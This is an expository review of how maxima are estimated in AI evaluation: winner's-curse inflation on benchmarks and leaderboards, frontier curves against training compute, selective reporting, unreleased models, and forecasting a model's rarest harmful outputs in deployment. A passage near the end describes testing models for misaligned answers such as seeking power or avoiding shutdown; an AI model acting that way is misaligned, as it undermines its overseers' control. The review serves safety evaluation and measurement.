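Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, explains that no general unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists. He credits Blumenthal and Cohen (1968) with the proof for two normal distributions, and Dhariyal and colleagues (1985) with extending it to any number of variables and many other distributions. If one model's true score is fixed at 50% and another's rises from 40% to 60%, the higher of the two stays at 50% until the scores are equal and then abruptly starts to rise. Under normal noise, the average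 value of any estimator changes smoothly as the true scores change, so it cannot match the higher true score across this whole range, as an unbiased estimator's would have to.

A common alternative is cross-validation, which picks the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another. Van Hasselt proves that this estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low on average whenever the wrong model might be picked. Its average error can also be larger than the plain maximum's. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. If both truly score 50%, the higher observed score is 2.8 points too high on average, while choosing on one half and scoring on the other is correct on average. If they truly score 55% and 50%, the higher observed score is on average 1.0 point too high, and the split estimate is 1.5 points too low. An estimate that tends to be too low makes a company's claim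 of a record more credible, but it is dangerous for testers who need to rule out a harmful ability.

### Inflation on public leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks from each benchmark and ranked the models again. They measured how far the winner's score in each sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the average excess to the full number of tasks. Using smaller samples and rescaling the result also makes the bootstrap work for maxima.

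The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 systems shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction lowered both by 0.9 points, to 78.3%, and other resampling methods gave adjustments of 1.1 to 1.2 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

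If all 173 systems had the same true score and independent errors, the inflation would be about 4.9 points. The actual inflation is smaller because most of the systems are not close to the top, and because all of them are tested on the same tasks. An easy selection of tasks raises every score, which doesn't give any one system an advantage over the others.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error of the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points, and from 1.41 to 0.21 points in simulations with known true scores. They warn that it can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. It accounts only for noise from the choice of tasks, not for any change in a model's score if it answered the same tasks again.

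Before the current leaderboards existed, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the random variation in benchmark results was about as large as the typical published improvement.

### The Capability Frontier study

Fowler and colleagues took maxima on a much finer scale. They ran 21 language models 10 times on each question of 16 benchmarks, which covered coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, instruction following and agent tasks. They wanted the success rate of the best model on each question, averaged over the benchmark.

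Estimates of what a pool of models can do are subject to two opposing biases. Reporting a single model's results understates what the whole pool can do, because different models solve different questions. Taking the highest observed success rate on each question overstates it, because ten runs per model give only a rough estimate of each rate, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high by chance. If 21 models each solve a question half the time, the highest of their observed rates averages 79%, although no choice of model can do better than 50%.

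Two methods remove the upward bias. One computes the estimate with different numbers of runs, fits a curve to the results and extends it to an unlimited number of runs. The other fits a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. This statistical model estimates a language model's success rate on a question partly from its results on similar questions, so a lucky series of runs counts for less.

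After the correction, the best single model on each benchmark had an average accuracy of 82.4%, and choosing the best model for each question raised the average to 88.8%. Fowler and colleagues report this as a 54% reduction in errors, which is the average of the reductions on the 16 benchmarks and so gives benchmarks with few errors left as much weight as hard ones. The reduction was 86% on a C++ benchmark where accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, but only 14% on Terminal-Bench, where it rose from 40.8% to 49.0%. The reduction is 36% when calculated from the two average accuracies.

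They also considered a judge that sees the answers and always recognises a correct one. With ten attempts from each model, accuracy rose to 95.2%, and errors fell by 82% on average. By their own figures, the average cost was $9.34 instead of $0.17, or about 55 times as much, although they describe this as a comparison at matched cost. They expect cheaper procedures, such as stopping at the first correct answer, could achieve the same gains.

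This calculation assumes a judge that is both perfect and free, and on some benchmarks the judge accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, has four options per question. With one attempt per model, the reported accuracy is 100%, but 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time. To always pick out that option, the judge would have to know the answer already. The 54% figure doesn't need a judge, but it assumes a router that knows in advance which model is best for each question. Fowler and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for routing, and no existing router has reached it.

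The uncorrected estimates of quality were too high by 1.2% on average. The correction was largest on BigCodeBench, where it lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%, and close to zero on several benchmarks where the models nearly always succeed. The uncorrected method underestimated cost, although the paper reports the average error of 37.5% as an overestimate. The uncorrected cost did not exceed the corrected cost on any of the 16 benchmarks, and averaged 5.42 cents, compared with 8.30 cents after correction. The uncorrected method therefore makes routing look cheaper than it is and overstates the savings.

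Ten runs are too few for the method that produced the 54% figure. In the paper's simulations, the excess followed a simple power law only after about 50 runs. With only ten, the paper fitted a more flexible curve with five adjustable parameters and extrapolated it to infinitely many runs. Comparisons with the second method and with artificial data provide some reassurance, but both methods depend on the same ten runs.

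All 11 authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that develops model routing, and large gains from choosing between models would help sell such a product. This is a reason to look closely at choices that enlarge the headline figures, such as averaging percentage reductions and assuming a free judge. It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the correction for noise lowers the reported gain.

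### Noise in frontier statistics

Estimators that wrap a surface around the best points assume that every observed point is attainable. Noise breaks this assumption. Simar (2003) warns in *How to Improve the Performances of DEA/FDH Estimators* that these estimators are very sensitive to extreme points that noise alone can produce. Their error is then about as large as the noise's standard deviation. Simar proposed a remedy that worked well in simulations when the noise was moderate.

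Economists more often use a stochastic frontier, which has an explicit noise term:

observed output = f(x) − u + v.

Here f(x) is the frontier, u is the amount by which a firm falls short of it, and v is the measurement error. u cannot be negative, while v can have either sign. *A New Mathematical Model for the Efficiency Calculation* (2019) points out that the analyst sees only the combined result, so separating u from v requires assumptions about how each is distributed. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) adds that different splits between u and v can fit the same data about equally well. Simar and Zelenyuk (2010), in *Stochastic FDH/DEA estimators for frontier analysis*, combine the two approaches to make envelopment estimators more robust to noise and outliers.

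Even if the analyst knows the exact size of the noise, recovering the edge takes an enormous amount of data. Goldenshluger and Tsybakov (2004), in *Estimating the endpoint of a distribution*, derived the best possible estimators for normal errors and for errors with a fixed limit, and Brunel, Klusowski and Yang (2018) extended their work in *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements*. For normal errors, the maximum of n results is close to the edge plus σ√(2 ln n) when n is very large, so the analyst can estimate the edge by subtracting σ√(2 ln n) from the maximum. If the analyst also knows the tail exponent, a refined version leaves an error that shrinks like 1/√(ln n). Halving that error requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 results to 100 million.

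In the example with an edge at 60% and noise of 5 points, the highest of 100 results averages 65.2%. The simple correction subtracts 15.2 points, so the estimate ends up about 10 points too low, which is worse than making no correction. With a million results, the estimate would still be about 6 points too low. The refined correction would give an estimate about 7 points too low with 100 results and 4 points too low with a million.

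A high observed score can come from a very good prompt with an ordinary error or from an ordinary prompt with a very lucky error. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the top results depend more on luck as the sample grows.

Evaluators can run a model again, whereas economists usually can't collect a second set of data for the same year. Suppose evaluators retest the five best of 100 prompts on 1,000 new questions each. This takes half as many questions as the first round and reduces the standard error from 5 points to about 1.5. The highest of the five new scores is still biased slightly upward, and the best prompt may not be among the five, but the remaining errors are much smaller than those of any correction based on the first round alone. A high quantile is also less sensitive than the maximum to a few lucky scores.

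Retesting helps only if the errors average to zero. *Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) studies measurements whose bias changes with the true value, such as estimates of how close two vehicles came to colliding. Qi proves that with such a bias, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the probability of a dangerous outcome. In one example, two situations produce identical observations, although the probability is 2.8% in one and 4.9% in the other. An automated grader that misjudges severe harms differently from mild ones could cause the same problem in AI testing, and testers would need independently checked cases to calibrate it.

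### Selective reporting and contamination

The corrections for the winner's curse depend on how many results competed for the top place, and selective reporting hides this number. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and publishes only the best score, noise pushes that score upward just as in the example of 20 equal models, but readers see a single result and have no reason to correct it.

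The leaderboard Chatbot Arena rates models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that two identical copies of one model, submitted to Chatbot Arena, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is within ordinary noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be, on average, about 20 points above the model's true score.

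Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing and report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although their summary of the same experiment gives about 100 points from 10. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains depend on the spread of the simulated scores, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. In its own simulation, the excess was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also points out that the excess fades as new users vote on the published model. It promised that if a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

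The two sides are partly measuring different things. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates lucky scores from real differences between versions. If one of 27 versions is truly better and the company releases it, its higher score is accurate. Comparing it with a rival that could submit only one version is still unfair, but the score is not a measurement error. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena's point about new votes is sound, but it does not apply to a fixed benchmark, where no new votes come in to correct a lucky published score.

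Contamination, where a model saw test questions or answers during training, also raises scores. More runs do not reduce this effect, because the memorized answers stay the same from run to run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, but OpenAI does not say how many of them the model solved from memory.

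Faulty tests can instead lower the maximum. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an uncontaminated model probably could not score much above 84%. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, which lowers scores, and others let incomplete solutions pass, which raises them.

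## Frontiers of model performance against training compute

Comparing models' benchmark scores against their training compute comes closest to the original boundary problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* is the closest counterpart to boundary estimation on such data. In it, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate the score a developer can expect from a given training budget.

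The study used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and about 2,400 more that the researchers tested themselves. The main analysis covers six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), and two tests of reasoning, BBH and MuSR.

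Most of these models are post-trained, meaning that someone trained an existing base model further. The study assigns each one the compute of its base model, so all versions of a base model share one horizontal position. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 leaderboard models, and only about two dozen base models appear ten or more times in any period. The data therefore provide detailed information about how scores vary at a few levels of compute, but much less about how the frontier changes between them.

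### A curve with 2% of models above it

Zhang and colleagues estimate the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute instead of the edge. Their method, quantile regression, penalises points above the curve more heavily than points below it. Under the pinball loss, a model that scores r above the curve adds 0.98 × r to the total penalty, and a model that scores r below it adds only 0.02 × r. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty for every model above it and increases the penalty for every model below it. The two effects balance when

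0.98 × (share of models above) = 0.02 × (share of models below),

which means that 2% of the models are above the curve.

The curve itself is S-shaped:

score = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. It starts near a floor of y₀, rises fastest in the middle and levels off at y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 100%. Because b cannot be negative, the estimated frontier never falls as compute rises, an assumption it shares with the free disposal hull. At 10^24 operations, the curve fitted to all periods together gives 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

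To make the fitting easier, Zhang and colleagues round off the sharp corner in the pinball loss. Models just below the curve then count as partly above it, which can push the curve up. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 60%, the true 98th percentile is 58.8%, but the rounded loss with their settings puts the curve at 60.4%, above the highest possible score. The effect on real data may be smaller, since prediction accuracy changed little when they varied the amount of rounding on two benchmarks.

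One objection to fitting a curve through the highest score in each band of compute is that the highest score depends on how many models the band contains. Suppose scores are drawn uniformly from 0 to 60% in two bands, with 10 models in the lower-compute band and 200 in the higher. The highest scores average 54.5% and 59.7%, so a curve through them rises by about five points even though compute made no difference. The 98th percentile of the underlying distribution is the same in both bands.

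A maximum can also depend on a single outlier. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best versions of the same base model reached 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may come from contamination or tuning to the benchmark.

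A high percentile is still hard to estimate at levels of compute with few models. The leaderboard's first period has 15 versions of Llama 2 13B, and a random group of 15 has a 74% chance of containing no model above the true 98th percentile. At these levels, the estimate depends mostly on neighbouring levels and on the assumed S shape.

Fitting the best observed results is easier to defend within a single controlled experiment. *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict market movements from outstanding buy and sell orders. It builds a free disposal hull using inference compute instead of training compute, and the lowest errors instead of the highest scores. It then fits a smooth curve to the points where the error improves and checks the curve against a type of model left out of the fit.

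### How the curve fared on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and calculated the share of the next period's models that scored at or below it. This share, called the coverage, should be 98%. They compared models only at levels of compute that both periods included.

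On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage, the percentage of models on or below the curve, was within two percentage points of the 98% target. At the low end of that range, 96% coverage, 4% of models would exceed the curve, twice the intended 2%.

| Form of the curve | Pinball loss on later models | Average coverage error on later models |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all levels of compute | 0.0062 | 3.6 points |
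| A separate score for each band of compute | 0.0050 | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 0.0049 | 2.4 points |
| S-shaped curve | 0.0049 | 2.2 points |

The S-shaped curve did about as well as the flexible one and has fewer parameters. But coverage is a weak test of whether a curve is too high. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a curve that is too high misses the 98% target by at most two points. A flat line at a score of 100% would be useless, yet its coverage error would be 2.0 points on every benchmark, slightly less than the S-shaped curve's. The pinball loss does penalize such a line. If models averaged 40%, the line's loss would be 0.012, more than twice that of the fitted curve.

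Each test also covers only about the next three months. Even over that short time, too many models exceeded the curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. This happened mainly when Zhang and colleagues tested the curve from the first period. Post-training also raises scores the most on these two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, base models already come close to the frontier, so better post-training has less room to raise the frontier.

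The roughly 2,400 newly tested models date from April 2024 to March 2026, so they test the curves over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues report that the leaderboard curves stayed above the best of these models on most benchmarks, with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5. They present this as support for the curves, but about 48 of 2,400 similar models should score above a well-calibrated 98th percentile on each benchmark. If almost none do, either the curve is too high or the newly tested models are weaker than those on the leaderboard.

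On MATH Level 5, the frontier moved mainly at high levels of compute. In a separate calculation based on model size and release date, the estimated 98th percentile on MATH Level 5 for small models (13 billion parameters) rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures come from the two ends of a fitted formula's date range, where it is least reliable, but even errors of 20 points would leave most of the rise on MATH Level 5.

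Some of this rise may come from compute, because the calculation holds only the number of parameters fixed, and training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes about ten times as much compute. Even so, the curve that combines all periods can badly mislead someone planning a new model. It gives 54% on MATH Level 5 at 10^24 operations, the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens. The formula for the latest models of that size gives 94%.

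### Why models exceed an estimated frontier

A new model can score above the curve because the original sample was too small, because the curve was meant to estimate a level below the frontier, or because developers have found better methods. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

If the sample was too small, omitted models from the same months should also exceed the curve more often than intended. Testing more of them would correct the estimate.

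A curve fitted to the 98th percentile leaves 2% of models above it, however many the analyst tests, and they can be far above it. If scores range from 0 to 60% and the tail exponent γ is 1, the 98th percentile is 1.2 points below the 60% edge. If γ is 4, it is 22.6 points below, because very few models score near the edge. A developer choosing a training budget may not mind this gap, but someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should not treat the curve as an upper limit.

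Better methods raise the frontier, so later models exceed the earlier curve more often than expected, while models from the original period that were left out of the sample do not. The newly tested models include both groups. Zhang and colleagues found that the notable exceptions on MATH Level 5 were models released after the leaderboard closed, which suggests that methods improved.

Counting the exceptions can exaggerate the evidence, however. Among 500 independent later models, about 10 should exceed an accurate curve, and it is very unlikely that 25 would do so by chance. But if 20 of those 25 are versions of one new base model, they are closer to one independent success than to 20. That success can still matter, because other developers may be able to copy the method behind it.

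### Movement along the frontier and movement of the frontier

Record scores can rise because developers use more compute, which moves them along an existing frontier, or because better methods raise the score attainable with the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates these two causes with a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression describes average performance instead of an upper percentile.

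They find that, between the first and last parts of this period, methods shared across the field improved MMLU-Pro scores by the same amount as 7.5 times more compute would have. They estimate that this would raise a model's score from 50% to about 67%. The improvement took about 20 months, so it amounts to less than three points per quarter. A test that covers only the next quarter could easily miss a change that small, which may explain why the MMLU-Pro frontier appeared stable in the leaderboard study.

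The record scores in Mertens and colleagues' data depended mostly on compute. GPT-4.5, the best model at the end, used almost 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

More recent records suggest that the frontier has since moved faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the top score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 166 two years later, with GPT-6 Astra, which is close to the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth did not speed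 up in 2024, it cannot explain the acceleration. Developers also began to spend more compute on reinforcement learning and on running the models, and the benefit would appear as an upward shift on a graph of scores against pre-training compute.

A series of records is a running maximum, so it also depends on how often companies release models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, but its main conclusions did not change when it repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between records. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compared their predictions with later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures. The fourth, a machine-learning benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.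 The three that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The leaderboard curves also failed most clearly on hard mathematics.

Researchers also measure the frontier horizontally, by estimating how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this amount falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, averages the decline over several capability levels and reports sixtyfold a year with a weighted mean but only sixteenfold with the median. These estimates vary too much to predict next year's frontier closely, but they all imply that an old frontier soon becomes too low.

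The least compute that reaches a given score depends on the pool of models, just as the highest score does. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by a factor of almost 8,000 when they included small developers. Small developers may use different methods, such as training on a larger model's answers, but a bigger pool would also be more likely to contain an unusually efficient model.

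Better methods can raise the frontier more at some levels of compute than at others. Epoch AI's newsletter describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Such an improvement makes the frontier steeper, which fits the movement on MATH Level 5 at high compute. But the experiment measured prediction error in much smaller models, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

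### Errors in compute estimates

Analysts usually estimate training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. This omits some of the compute behind a model's score. The leaderboard study counts only the base model's pre-training, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter, developers publish too little about post-training to establish a trend in its compute. The formula also omits compute used to train another model that supplied training data. For example, according to the newsletter, DistilBERT learned from a larger model and kept 97% of that model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Someone who had to train the larger model first would not save any compute.

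Because the frontier rises with compute, an error in a model's estimated compute has much the same effect as an error in its score. Suppose a model that truly scores 50% used three times as much compute as the analyst thinks. By the regression of Mertens and colleagues, a typical model with the true amount would score about nine points more than one with the listed amount, so this model looks about nine points better for its compute than it is. The frontier is especially sensitive to such errors because models with underestimated compute are more likely to end up near it. Testing the models on more questions would not correct these errors in compute.

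Even when compute estimates are accurate, models differ widely in how efficiently they use training compute. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Among models with the same compute and a typical score of 50%, this corresponds to scores from about 35% to 65%. Errors in the compute estimates may account for some of this spread.

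### Models missing from public data

Public data also omit models that companies have trained but not released. In November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave outsiders a partial view of these models. Its appendix listed Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese technology press article, reports that Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's own capability index. The public models Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. The best internal model therefore scored about four points higher than the best public one, about twice the gap between the two public models.

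This case shows that the public frontier was too low, but not by how much at a given level of compute. Plotting Model 4 on a graph would require its training compute, which outsiders often lack even for models they know about. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of an earlier Anthropic model, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so it relied on guesses based on the company's total compute supply. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

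Companies withhold both weak and strong models, which shifts percentiles in opposite directions. If developers publish only the better half of the models they train, the 98th percentile of public models is the 99th percentile of all models. If they instead withhold the best 2%, it is only about the 96th. Testing the curve on later public models would not reveal either error if companies kept choosing what to release in the same way. Models trained with less compute are also missing because, as Epoch AI notes, they are less likely to have public documentation.

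Some missing models become public later. METR (2026) recorded observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9. It judged the model a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. An analyst who dates models by when they become public would place that step weeks too late, and could mistake a delayed release for a new improvement in methods. Dating models by when training finished would avoid this error, but companies often don't publish that date.

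## Forecasting the worst behaviour in deployment from a smaller test

Even when testers have full access to a model, their results can miss its worst behaviour, because the model receives far more inputs in deployment than in any test. If a model fails on a random input with probability p, it passes m independent tests with probability (1 − p)^m, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/m. A model with no failures in 1,000 tests could therefore, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail on about 300 of 100,000 deployment inputs.

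Testers learn more if they give each input a continuous risk score instead of a pass or a fail. But the highest score in the test is unlikely to remain the highest in a much larger deployment. Suppose that m test inputs and n deployment inputs are independent draws from the same distribution and that no two scores are equal. Each of the n + m inputs is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that some deployment input exceeds every test input is

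n/(n + m).

For a test of m = 1,000 inputs and a deployment of n = 100,000, the chance that the highest score overall occurs in deployment is 99%, and on average about 100 deployment inputs exceed the highest test score. To have a 95% chance of containing the highest score overall, the test would need 19 times as many inputs as the deployment.

The formula holds for any distribution of scores, so it gives no information about the size of the excess. That size depends on how quickly scores rise as inputs become rarer, which testers have to extrapolate.

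### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the elicitation probability of an input, which is the probability that one randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An input with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually look harmless in a single trial, but it is much more likely to cause a failure than one with a probability of one in a billion.

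They convert each probability p into a risk score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can continue upwards without predicting a probability above 100%.

Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, one of the three types in extreme value theory. At high enough scores in such a tail, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls almost linearly as the score rises. They estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all inputs would score above the i-th highest of m test scores. They then use least squares to fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and the logarithms of their estimated shares, and extend the line to higher scores. The forecast for n deployment inputs is the score at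 which the line reaches a share of 1/n.

The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test inputs has an elicitation probability of 10^(−4), the tenth-riskiest has 10^(−6), and the scores between them lie exactly on a line. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4 over this tenfold step, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67 for 10,000 inputs, and once more gives 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for 100,000 inputs is therefore 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, about 170 times the highest probability in the test.

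The forecast is sensitive to the slope. In the table, the riskiest test input stays at 10^(−4) and only the lower end of the line changes.

| Tenth-highest probability in the test | Forecast for 10,000 inputs | Forecast for 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−5) | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 10^(−6) | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 10^(−7) | 0.5% | 4.9% |

A *lower* tenth-highest score leads to a higher forecast, because it makes the scores rise more steeply.

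Inputs other than the riskiest one also add to the danger. If the whole tail in the middle row follows the line, and users sample one reply to each of 100,000 inputs, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 12%, seven times the forecast for the riskiest input alone. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when no single input has a high elicitation probability.

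### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 inputs on each of 19 dangerous topics. For two Claude models and the base models behind them, they used token probabilities to calculate, without sampling, how likely each model was to give one fixed harmful answer. Then they made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 inputs and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other inputs.

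The line's forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. The comparison method, which fitted a normal curve to all the test scores (equivalent to a log-normal distribution for −log p), was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The line underestimated in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. For a safety decision, this difference in how often the methods underestimate may matter more than the average error.

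Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 inputs reduced the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, but reduced the log-normal fit's only from 2.4 to 2.3. Most of the added inputs are ordinary, and ordinary inputs dominate the log-normal curve because it is fitted to every score. The line is fitted only to the ten highest scores, which lie further into the tail when the test is larger.

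Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The line's advantage was greater in forecasts of how common dangerous inputs are. They chose thresholds between 10% and 90% and used only test sets with almost no inputs above the threshold. The line's estimate of how often such inputs occur was wrong by 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit.

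A fixed answer defines harm narrowly, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 or 500 replies per input and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

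Sampling noise, however, inflates the ten highest scores through the winner's curse. Suppose 10,000 inputs all have a true elicitation probability of 0.1% and testers sample 100 replies to each. The highest observed rate will usually be 3%, thirty times the true value. Retesting the top inputs would reduce this error, as it does for benchmark scores.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by asking a model multiple-choice questions under many system prompts. The line's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. On questions where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the line's error was 14 points and the log-normal fit's was 18. These are the questions a developer would need to forecast, and the line was only slightly better on them.

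In these experiments, the deployment was at most a thousand times as large as the test, and its inputs always came from the same source as the test inputs. The second condition would not hold if attackers learned from failed attempts.

### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the error of this forecast mathematically. For tails that are nearly straight, they show that

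forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank noise + curvature − missing inputs.

A positive total means that the forecast is too high.

Rank noise would remain even if the tail were exactly straight and the test contained every kind of input. The fit assigns each top score a fixed share, such as 1/(m + 1) for the highest, but the true share varies from test to test. The assigned share is correct on average, but the line uses its logarithm, which is not. On a logarithmic average, the highest test score is about 1.8 times as rare as its assigned share implies, the second-highest 1.3 times and the tenth-highest 1.05 times. The fit therefore places the top scores too close together, which makes the line rise too steeply.

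Jones and colleagues predict the logarithm of the share from the score, then solve the equation for the score. When the ten points don't lie exactly on a line, this gives a steeper slope than predicting the score directly from the logarithm. If the squared correlation between the two is 0.9, for example, the slope is 11% steeper. A smaller effect in the opposite direction comes from forecasting the score that one input in n exceeds, which is slightly below the highest of n scores on average.

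The forecast is too high on average when the tail is exactly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the excess for large tests with ten fitted scores. One unit in the table is the amount the score rises when inputs become 2.7 times rarer.

| Deployment size divided by test size | Average excess of the forecast | Equivalent to overstating the deployment size by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 units | 1.3 |
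| 10 | 0.79 units | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.53 units | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 units | 9.6 |

In the worked example, where the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, this excess would make the typical forecast about 4.4% when the true highest probability is 1.7%. This is consistent with the main experiment, where only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates, although curvature may also have contributed to that result.

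Changing the assigned shares can remove this bias, but most of the noise would remain. For a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum's figures give an average excess of 1.0 units and a standard deviation of about 3.1. An error of 3.1 units is equivalent to getting the deployment size wrong by a factor of about 20. Schwarzer and Niekum show that no forecast of this general kind, using the same ten scores, could reduce the mean squared error by much more than half.

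Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. In the worked example, −log p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 per tenfold step within the test, which gives a forecast of 1.7%. If the factor drops to 1.3 beyond the test, because scores rise more slowly among rarer inputs, the true highest probability is only 0.4%. If the factor instead rises to 1.8, the true value is 5.8%.

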